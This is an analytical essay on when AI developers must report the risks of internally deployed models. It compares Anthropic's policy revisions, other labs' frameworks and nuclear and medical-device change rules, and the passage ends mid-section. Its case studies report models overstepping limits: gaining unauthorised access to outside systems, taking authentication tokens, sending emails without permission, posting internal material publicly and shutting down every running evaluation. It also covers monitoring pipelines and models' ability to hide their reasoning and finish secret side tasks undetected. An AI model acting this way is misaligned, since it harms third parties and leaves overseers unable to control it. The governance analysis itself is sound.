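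METR's example framework lists the kind of concrete events that this rule lacks. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests before widening a model's access, tools or uses. It carries out a full risk assessment if the model's behaviour, configuration or permissions change materially, or if the assumptions behind its acceptance of the risk do. It also updates its reports on released models after such changes, and after serious incidents or near misses. But it issues its internal use risk reports every three months, regardless of these events. The developer could find in January that a new permission had made a model much more dangerous, and not report it until the end of March.

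| Case | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | METR's example framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only variant opened to many staff | Update within 14 days | Report, if the wider use is significant | Light tests first; next quarterly report |
| Reasoning outside human language | Update within 14 days | Report only if "significant change" covers risk as well as use | Full assessment; next quarterly report |
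| Old model with new permissions | Update within 14 days, if expanded access brings it into scope | Report, as a new privileged use | Light tests first; next quarterly report |
| Training error found later | Update within 14 days, if the model is in scope | Report only if "significant change" covers risk as well as use | Full assessment; next quarterly report |
| Incident at another company | Update if it undermines the developer's own argument | Next 90-day report | Next quarterly report |

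The approaches work well together. A developer could use METR's events to notice changes, ask whether each one breaks the safety case, and write a new risk report if it does. Charnock and colleagues also suggest several disclosures that a developer could turn into numerical limits, such as how long agents work without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A company might decide in advance that a report is due when its agents' typical unsupervised run goes from minutes to hours, or when experts review less than 80 percent of changes. These limits are only illustrations, but an outsider could check either of them.

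### Why a calendar backstop is still useful

A risk trigger depends on somebody noticing the change. A calendar backstop makes the developer reassess the risk even if nobody has noticed anything, so it catches small changes that add up. It is also much easier to enforce, because a regulator can see a missing quarterly report but not a change the company has overlooked.

If a developer reports only every 90 days, an important change at a random time waits an average of 45 days for a report. Adding a 14-day trigger cuts the wait to 14 days for changes the developer notices. If the developer misses one in five changes, and those wait for the next periodic report, the average wait is about 20 days.

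A periodic report also suits risks that don't belong to any one model. Monitoring and security usually protect many models at once, so it makes sense to examine them together. METR assessed internal agents at four companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and designed the assessment to cover each company as a whole and to be repeatable at intervals, independent of product releases. METR tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026, but it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so periodic reports that far apart also need to be supplemented by reports triggered by events.

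The decision tree counts three months from "the last report". If targeted updates qualify as reports, a company that sent an update on its monitoring every ten weeks would never have to write a quarterly report, and could leave its argument about means unexamined for years. Counting from the last full report would prevent this.

A safety case may not stay valid for three months. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend that developers state and justify how long an argument stays valid. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an early warning threshold, any model it developed before the next regular round of tests would stay below the dangerous level. That assumption is reasonable only if models improve between rounds by less than the gap between the two levels. If the company expected its models to close that gap in eight weeks, its report should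 expire in less than eight weeks, whatever the legal schedule.

### Frequent changes and self-monitoring

If significant changes are frequent, as Charnock and colleagues expect they may be, targeted updates relieve some of the pressure to rush. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of models anyone can download re-test the affected components after a material change in training, tools or design, instead of relying on the old assessment. If the same approach were applied to internal use, a new permission would call for fresh security tests but not another study of whether the model helps people make weapons.

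A company can also automate part of the monitoring. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "living" safety case for systems that change constantly. The developer links each claim to performance indicators with alert thresholds, and compares each new version with the previous one. Most changes would then pass without a new report. But the developer should also compare each version with the one in the last report, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed.

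A company can also reduce the number of reports by arguing at the start that a model is safe across a range of uses. For example, it might show that the model is safe for up to 500 engineers, with access to test servers but not to training systems. Any change within those limits would need no update. A wider range means fewer reports but is harder to justify.

The objection that developers would be judging themselves is harder to answer. A company that wants to keep using a model has a reason to decide that its safety case still holds, and even honest staff may be slow to see faults in an argument they wrote. Outside reviewers can help, but a 14-day deadline is too short for a full review. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four person-months. Outsiders could instead review the conditions in advance. If they have already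 agreed that a monitoring rate below 80 percent breaks the argument, the company has much less room to argue that 75 percent is acceptable.

### When released models raise the bar

Delaney and colleagues judge acceptable safety by a marginal-risk standard, which adds a third baseline of everything the public can get from anyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own systems or only its competitors'.

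A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a rogue employee has a 3 percent chance of carrying out some attack with the best public model and a 5 percent chance with the company's internal one. The internal model's marginal risk is 2 percentage points. If a rival then releases a model that also gives a 5 percent chance, that marginal risk falls to zero, though the internal model is as dangerous as before. If the company's next model raises the chance to 7 percent, it adds 2 points again and looks no worse than the first one did. In relative terms it looks better, since going from 5 to 7 percent is a smaller proportional rise than going from 3 to 5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

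But absolute figures don't stop the threshold from rising. If companies may also count the systems they expect their rivals to release, each could justify acting recklessly because it expects the others to. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in publishing details of internal governance, because a company could point to a competitor with weaker rules to justify not improving its own.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available, is still a fair test of how much an internal model helps a rogue employee. But it needs evidence, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The test also works badly for sabotage by the model itself, because a rival's public chatbot has no access to this company's training code. For sabotage, the relevant baseline is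 the same company operating without the model.

A developer should therefore use marginal risk inside a report, as one argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to decide whether a report is due. The scope question in the decision tree breaks this rule because it lets a company exempt its internal models by releasing something equally dangerous. Comparing each system with the last report avoids the problem, since no release by the company or its rivals can change that report.

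## How developers' own policies word the trigger

Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic decides when those 30 days begin. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written rules about when to assess an internal system, but those rules don't require a report on its internal use. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of medical devices have had to decide for decades which changes to take to a regulator, and the rules they follow break that judgement into written questions.

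### Anthropic's rules of February 2026

Before Anthropic adopted regular risk reports, it used a trigger that applied to each new model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. The baseline stayed fixed at Opus 4.5. Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

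Two weeks later, the company replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy, including the fourfold compute rule. In version 3.0, Anthropic undertakes to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. It won't publish one with each new model. Between reports, two events call for a discussion of a single model, known as an off-cycle update, which can appear in a system card:

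- Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any in the most recent Risk Report.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model "could pose significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic applies a capability test to the models it releases and a risk test to the ones it keeps internal. A model that is far better at mathematics would call for an update if released, but probably not if it stayed internal, with no tools and only 20 researchers using it. A new version of an existing model that is no more capable, but doesn't refuse requests and can start training runs, would probably call for an update if kept internal but not if released.

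A footnote in version 3.0 limits the risk test to four risks: helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, helping them make new ones, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research in fields such as AI.

Anthropic doesn't say how large a "significant" risk is or which tests would show one, but any model it deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is always in scope. This rule is useful because it depends on how staff use the model rather than on a test score. But a model that runs thousands of experiments under a plan a researcher approves every week is arguably not fully autonomous, so the rule may not apply until long after a model has become important to the company's research.

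The 30-day period starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff first use the model. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic determines on 1 May that it is significantly riskier, the discussion is due by 31 May, 91 days after use began. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination and lists no events that require anyone to consider making it. If Anthropic never makes the determination, the next Risk Report can also omit the model.

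In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss its decisions since the previous report to deploy in-scope models internally, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable in light of new information. This review might expose a poor decision to start using a model, but only months after staff acted on it.

### How the wording changed by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times over the next four and a half months. The table compares the versions whose rules for internal models differ.

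| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for including an internal model in a Risk Report | Public models | Models in a prior Risk Report | Models in a prior Risk Report |
| Baseline for an off-cycle update on an internal model | Public models | Models in a prior Risk Report | Any model whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
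| Risks that count for internal models | Weapons, sabotage, automated research | Weapons, sabotage, automated research | High-stakes misalignment, automated research |
| Deadline for that update | 30 days from determination | 30 days from determination | 30 days from determination |
| Date a Risk Report describes | Publication | Publication | Up to 30 days before publication |

The change of baseline in version 3.1 could make an internal model either more or less likely to need its own Risk Report. Under version 3.0, releasing a risky model immediately raised the baseline for internal models. From April, only a Risk Report could raise it. But a report can cover internal models as well as released ones, and once it covers an internal model, the next one has to be significantly riskier than that model, rather than any released model, to need a new report.

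Anthropic doesn't mention the new baseline in the changelog for version 3.1, even though that edit can determine whether a model is in scope. It describes three other revisions there and mentions minor edits for style or clarity.

Version 3.2 dealt with external review. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", according to the changelog. The notes for version 3.4 list no further change to that approach, so the current wording almost certainly dates from May. It allows the analysis that sets the baseline to come from a Risk Report, a system card or another public document.

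The difference between versions 3.1 and 3.4 matters when a release falls between two reports. Suppose a January Risk Report covers model A, and in March Anthropic releases model B with a system card that analyses its misalignment risks. In April, staff start using model C, which is significantly riskier than A but about as risky as B. Under version 3.1, Anthropic would owe an update on C within 30 days of determining that C is significantly riskier than A. Under version 3.4, it wouldn't, because it has already analysed B, which is about as risky. The next Risk Report would still have to cover C if staff were using it on the date the report describes.

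The newer rule avoids repeating an analysis that readers already have. But a system card may focus on how customers will use a model and include little about what the model could do with access to training code. If the analysis of B is thin, Anthropic would still not have to write a thorough one of C until the next report.

By July, Anthropic had also dropped chemical and biological weapons from the risks that count for internal models, though they still count when it releases a model. Most of this danger probably comes from release, because customers greatly outnumber employees. But an internal model that greatly increased what a rogue employee or a thief could do with a pathogen would no longer call for an update, and a Risk Report wouldn't have to cover it.

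The minimum for autonomous research also became weaker, perhaps by accident. In version 3.0, the 30-day rule applied to any internal model in scope, which included every model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Version 3.4 has a separate test for off-cycle updates and mentions autonomous research only in the paragraph on what a Risk Report covers. On a literal reading, a model doing such research must appear in the next Risk Report but doesn't automatically start the 30 days, though Anthropic might well judge it significantly riskier anyway.

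Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. A Risk Report describes the models and practices in place on that day. Anthropic explained that it wanted these reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is difficult if staff have to incorporate last-minute changes. But a model that enters use the day after a coverage date misses that report, which may appear 30 days later, and the next report may be another six months away. Unless someone determines that the model is significantly riskier, the public could wait about seven months for an account of it.

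The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* points out that Anthropic's August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi comments that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Another revision may follow. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

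### Who decides at Anthropic

The rules for off-cycle updates use the phrase "we determine" without specifying who decides. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the decision presumably falls to that person. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

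Anthropic has no comparable procedure for when it decides that a model is not significantly riskier. It doesn't commit to recording its reasons or getting a second person's agreement. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but the review excludes substantive outcomes. The firm could compare the date of a recorded determination with the date of publication, but it would have much more trouble finding a determination that Anthropic should have made and didn't.

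The wording also fits some of the hard cases badly. If Anthropic lets an old model merge code without review, the change might not trigger a new report, because the test is whether a model is riskier than those already analysed, and the old model is one of them. Anthropic could compare the model's present risk with the risk it described earlier, but the text doesn't require that. For changes to safeguards, the company undertakes to track noteworthy departures from the monitoring that a Risk Report describes and to report them, generally in the next Risk Report. A serious weakening of monitoring could therefore go unreported for months, even though it might undermine the safety case for every internal model at once.

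In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, welcome the new policy's coverage of internal models. But they also observe that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy guarantees an external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an external review.

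Williams and Freund make another point that helps explain why Anthropic might prefer the new system. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have required expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A determination under the current off-cycle rule requires only a published analysis. The company therefore has much less reason to avoid one, though the reason is not negligible, since competitors could learn from the analysis about a model they didn't know existed.

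In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi goes further and calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Because Anthropic built it around flexibility and can change it at any time, thezvi writes, "the central principle is trust". The four quick revisions support this reading. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what has changed, but it did not list the change of baseline in April, so an outsider has to compare the texts line by line to catch every change.

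Anthropic also handles laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from this policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the company's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, California probably couldn't fine Anthropic for missing the 30-day deadline unless the company moved that deadline into its compliance framework.

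Even a company that applies its policy honestly may report late if the deadline starts only once it notices that the trigger has been met. UA.News reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration in model development immediately and might fail to recognise one in time in future.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI's examples include models it plans to release and AI agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its staff use. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also counts if it means the earlier reports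 no longer reasonably apply.

OpenAI therefore uses a capability test where Anthropic uses a risk test. An internal agent that was no more capable than its predecessor but had far wider permissions wouldn't count as a frontier-advancing agent, though it might count as a significant change in deployment. That second criterion is close to the validity question in Delaney and colleagues' decision tree, because it depends on whether an existing document still holds. But OpenAI's examples of such a change are product decisions such as releasing a model's weights, so staff could easily overlook a new permission on an internal server.

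If a system is covered, staff write a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI commits to publish its findings for major deployments, but the April 2025 version of the policy has no trigger for a risk report on internal use. A powerful internal agent could therefore go through the process without anyone outside OpenAI learning that it existed.

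Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind carries out a full risk assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It does another for later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Google DeepMind's rule for internal use is narrower. Once a model reaches certain capability levels for AI research and development, staff review a safety case before deploying it on a large scale inside the company. This is better than Anthropic's rule in one respect, because the review comes before the use. But the rule requires nothing until the model reaches a level that Google DeepMind already considers dangerous, and it is unclear how many users or tasks make a deployment large-scale.

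Google DeepMind's framework has no trigger for an internal use risk report either. The company aims to tell the appropriate government authorities when a model has reached one of the framework's critical levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under that provision, it doesn't have to tell them anything if it believes its safeguards are working.

Under Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, staff choose the relevant tests while they are still planning a model, even one meant only for internal use. This is earlier than the other developers start, but choosing tests doesn't by itself make a report due.

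### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants often replace pumps, rewrite procedures and run experiments. If each change needed a licence amendment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would have little time for other work. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an operator make a change without the NRC's prior approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the operator's licence and the answer to each of eight questions is no.

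The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses the accidents it might suffer. In simplified form, the operator asks whether the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report analyses, or in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions (two questions);
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction (two questions);
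- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two questions);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

If any answer is yes, the operator needs approval before making the change. If every answer is no, the operator must keep a written evaluation that explains why and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years. Like an AI developer, the operator makes the initial judgement itself, but the NRC's inspectors can read its record of each decision not to ask for approval.

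Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 defines "minimal" with numbers, without which it could be as vague as "significant". A change that more than doubles the likelihood of a malfunction isn't minimal. For radiation, a single change may raise the dose the operator currently calculates by no more than a tenth of the gap between that dose and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 units, a change may add 1 unit when the calculated dose is 15, but only 0.1 when it is 24. The allowance shrinks as the dose nears the limit. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends paying attention to smaller gains when a model is close to a dangerous capability.

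The trigger in an earlier version of the rule was too sensitive. It required approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident, and NRC staff came to read this as covering any increase, however small. In 1999 the NRC added the word "minimal" so that operators could make trivial changes without approval.

A weakness of the rule is that operators update the safety report as they modify the plant, so they compare each new change with the current plant rather than the original. Ten successive changes that each used a tenth of the remaining gap would together use about 65 percent of the original gap, unless the dose passed one of the NRC's other guideline figures first. Comparing each AI model with the previous version causes the same problem.

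### When a changed medical device needs a new submission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids that problem by keeping the baseline fixed. It clears many medical devices through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before selling a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the intended use.

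That regulation alone is no more precise than the AI companies' policies. In 2017 the FDA published *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* and companion guidance on software, which set out the decision as flowcharts. For a software change, the manufacturer first asks whether the change is only meant to strengthen cybersecurity or restore the device to its cleared specification. If so, it usually just documents the change. Otherwise it asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device didn't effectively control, whether it requires a new safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect how well the device performs its medical function.

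The manufacturer compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, not with its own most recent version. If it has made nine small changes since that clearance, it considers the tenth both by itself and together with the other nine. As long as someone has kept a record of the changes, their combined effect can't go unnoticed.

The FDA also treats the manufacturer's purpose as evidence. A change intended to significantly improve safety or effectiveness probably needs a new submission. The same reasoning would apply to an internal AI model that a developer has spent months training to be a much better researcher.

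A manufacturer first assesses whether a changed device needs a new submission, then runs its usual tests on the device. If the results are unexpected, it has to reconsider. An AI developer could likewise decide before launch that a model needs no new report, and that decision would lapse if the model behaved in ways its staff didn't predict.

Some products, including devices that contain AI, change too often for a fresh submission each time. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. It can then make any change within the plan without another submission. A risk report could cover the weekly retraining of an internal AI model in the same way.

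### Written questions for internal models

An AI developer could replace "significantly riskier" with questions about its last risk report. Before using a new model, or changing how staff use an old one, it might ask whether the change would:

1. make any harm that the report analyses more than minimally likelier or worse, for example by taking a test score above the ceiling on which the report relied;
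2. open a route to harm that the report doesn't consider;
3. take a safeguard below the minimum in the report, such as a required rate of catching planted sabotage;
4. make one of the report's methods of gathering evidence unreliable.

A report would be due if any answer were yes. If every answer were no, a named employee would sign a short explanation and keep it on file.

These questions would catch several cases that current policies can miss. If a company let an old model merge code without review, the answer to the second question would probably be yes, even though the model itself hadn't changed. If a model reasoned outside human language and the company had relied on reading its reasoning, the answer to the fourth would be yes. The answer to the fourth would also be yes if the company discovered that staff had accidentally trained a model against its written reasoning, as long as the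 company also asked the questions when it learned something new about a model already in use.

The questions are harder to answer for AI than for a nuclear plant. Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, and can often calculate whether a modification doubles the chance of a malfunction. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems sabotaging their developers, so an estimate of that likelihood would mostly be guesswork. A developer should therefore write the first question in terms of things it can measure, such as test scores and monitoring rates, and rely on the other three for what it can't.

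Two other features of the older rules would be easier to copy. Both rules apply before the change, so operators and manufacturers can't make it first and explain it a month later, as Anthropic's 30-day rule allows. Both also require a written record when a change doesn't meet the trigger.

Written questions don't help if the baseline document is wrong. In the 1990s, the NRC found that the operator of the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut had for years moved the entire core into its spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety report described moving only part of it as the normal practice. An AI company could make the same mistake if its engineers gradually gave a model more work than the risk report describes. Before answering the questions for a new model, the company should check how staff are using the old one.

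## How the judgement was made for particular models, and who can check it

Anthropic published risk analyses of three new models between February and August 2026. It covered Claude Opus 4.6 because of an earlier promise, Claude Mythos Preview because it was announcing the model, and an unreleased model it calls Model 2 because a regular report was due. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed trouble with its internal agents after they had broken into another company's systems.

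Outsiders can check some of these judgements, but their reviews come late. METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, and both times Anthropic announced a newer model before METR published its review.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy required a detailed argument about misalignment for any model that crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, so that rule didn't require a report. Anthropic wrote one anyway because of its promise about models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5.

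The promise made the judgement much easier, because staff could readily tell that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5. Any company that struggles to apply its main threshold could do the same by picking a lower one that it knows a new model has passed.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the report five days later. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* lists some of the evidence. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, it sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. In rare cases it sent emails without permission. During pilot use inside Anthropic, it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which are digital keys to an account or system. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

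Staff must have been using the model before its release to see what it did with the tokens, so a trigger based on first internal use would have produced a report earlier. A capability trigger might not have produced one at all. Anthropic's models had been improving by about 15 points a year on its in-house version of Epoch's index. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so at that pace it would have scored roughly 3 points higher, too small a rise to meet the 4-point rule in the earlier worked example.

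Anthropic also lacked a piece of evidence when it wrote the February report, and would have lacked it whatever had triggered the report. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic didn't find this out until August.

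### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. It held the model back for 24 hours before connecting it to internal tools that let it act by itself. A team from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model would try to steal its own weights or was underperforming on purpose, and replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents.

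The review came at the right time, but it was too short. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment chapter in the model's system card, the review missed the most concerning behaviours. In internal testing, one early version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Another shut down every evaluation running on the system when a user had asked it to end only one. Staff can recognise an openly hostile model in a day, but they may need weeks of ordinary use to see a behaviour that occurs once in many thousands of tasks.

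Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, and published its analysis the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a section on how the model changed the findings of the last Risk Report, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines the model's misalignment risk at greater length. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but higher than for its previous models, and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

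#### When the 30 days began

The 30-day deadline in Anthropic's policy runs from the company's own determination. The policy took effect on 24 February, the same day staff started using Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had made its determination that day, the analysis would have been due by 26 March, 12 days before the company published it. If Anthropic made the determination on 8 March or later, it published on time.

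The dates when internal use began and when Anthropic announced the model aren't enough to tell which of these happened. Anthropic may also have relied on its separate rule for released models, since it gave some outside organisations access in April.

Most other triggers would have given a clearer answer. Judging by Anthropic's published graph, the score on its in-house index rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later, twice the 4-point threshold. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. A capability trigger would have required a report as soon as staff had run the tests. A 14-day rule would have required one by 10 March. A quarterly schedule would have been slower than what Anthropic did, because the next report would not have been due until May, three months after the February Risk Report.

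### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) came out on the 14th and describes the company's models as of 15 July. It covers two models that Anthropic hadn't released. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect many people to use it, even inside the company. Model 2 was more important because staff were using it heavily, along with Mythos 5, to write code, run autonomous agents and generate training data.

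Anthropic says in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. The label "exploratory" is therefore a poor guide to how much staff depend on a model. A company that exempted exploratory models from its risk reports could exempt the one that writes much of its code.

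#### Why the report covered them

The baseline for the August report was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which came before Mythos Preview. Model 2's advance over the models in that report included the whole jump to Mythos Preview and a further improvement, so it belonged in the August report on almost any reading of "significantly riskier".

Anthropic focused its main misalignment argument on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and discussed its other models briefly, much as Delaney and colleagues advise.

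It is harder to judge whether Model 2 should have had its own analysis before August. Under the July wording of the policy, that depended on whether Model 2 was significantly riskier than Mythos 5, which had become the baseline because Anthropic had analysed its risks in a system card in June.

#### How much better Model 2 was

Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. It didn't consider the improvement comparable to the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The measurements that thezvi takes from the report point in different directions:

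- On Anthropic's in-house capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.
- On CoBench, a set of past technical problems from inside Anthropic, Model 2 identified the root cause of 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85 percent on CoBench. Model 2's score was more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to that level. A 4-point rule on the general index would not have required a report on Model 2, but a rule based on AI research skills might well have. CoBench is the more relevant test because staff were using Model 2 for research and engineering. thezvi suspects that the index understates the model's abilities because Anthropic may not have given it many general skills.

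Anthropic left out the CoBench problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers Mythos Preview's score more than other models' scores. Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview would probably be smaller on the full set of problems. The filter doesn't favour Model 2 over Mythos 5 in the same way.

Anthropic was also less confident than in February that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models. A company in that position has to rely more on what its staff tell it, at the time when it most needs to notice a jump.

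#### Before staff used Model 2

Anthropic now reviews a model before deploying it internally. According to thezvi, Anthropic first allowed limited use of Model 2 in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied mainly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. thezvi welcomes the review but questions how small it was, since the greatest danger may come from widespread internal use.

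The limited first stage is a good idea because it produces evidence about the actual model while restricting the harm it could do. It also gives the company a natural time to publish a report. If Anthropic had to publish an analysis before moving from limited to general use, it wouldn't have to decide whether Model 2 was "significantly" riskier than Mythos 5.

The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic had to publish a scheduled report. Without that requirement, Anthropic could have kept using its best model without telling anyone, as long as it judged the model no more than slightly riskier than Mythos 5.

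### Why the misalignment rating rose

The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, rather than to Model 2.

Press accounts give the same general reason but differ on the details. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026) puts misalignment under "Threat Model 2", which it describes as a category of smaller hazards. In Anthropic's report, misalignment is the first threat model and concerns catastrophic harm. The article also dates the disclosure of the incidents to June, but Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

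There were three incidents at that point, and the one from January later brought the total to four. In each, Anthropic had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models then gained access to other organisations' systems. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research Meant to Keep* describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and read somebody's personal information.

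Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because of the added uncertainty. thezvi would have been inclined to choose "medium". Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic doesn't tie these words to numbers. Anthropic has also used them inconsistently. As first released, the Mythos 5 system card rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, and seven weeks later it raised the rating to "low".

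No capability trigger would have led to this revision, because the models hadn't improved, but a trigger based on whether the old safety case still held would have. Anthropic changed its rating 15 days after disclosing the incidents, one day longer than Delaney and colleagues would allow. However, a regular report happened to be due then. If the incidents had come to light in September, the company could have waited much longer under its policy.

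#### What the rating rests on

Anthropic's argument depends most on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to reason, plan and act without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, several of the other claims fail too, because they rely on the absence of observed plotting as evidence that there isn't any.

The argument also depends on monitoring. One monitor, running on Opus 4.6, reads the output and written reasoning from much of the models' internal work. A second, running on Opus 4.8, reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an impactful action. Software then filters and summarises the alerts, and people read about 50 records a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that it also discarded most of the real cases in two of the tests.

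This is useful evidence because it gives outsiders specific things to dispute, but it goes out of date quickly. By 1 September, 18 days after the report, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at finishing secret side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is directly relevant to the most important claim in the August report. Because Anthropic was releasing Mythos 5.1, it updated its argument in the system card and kept the rating at "low". For a similar model that it kept internal, Anthropic would have provided an update only if it had judged the model significantly riskier.

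#### An error passed on by comparison

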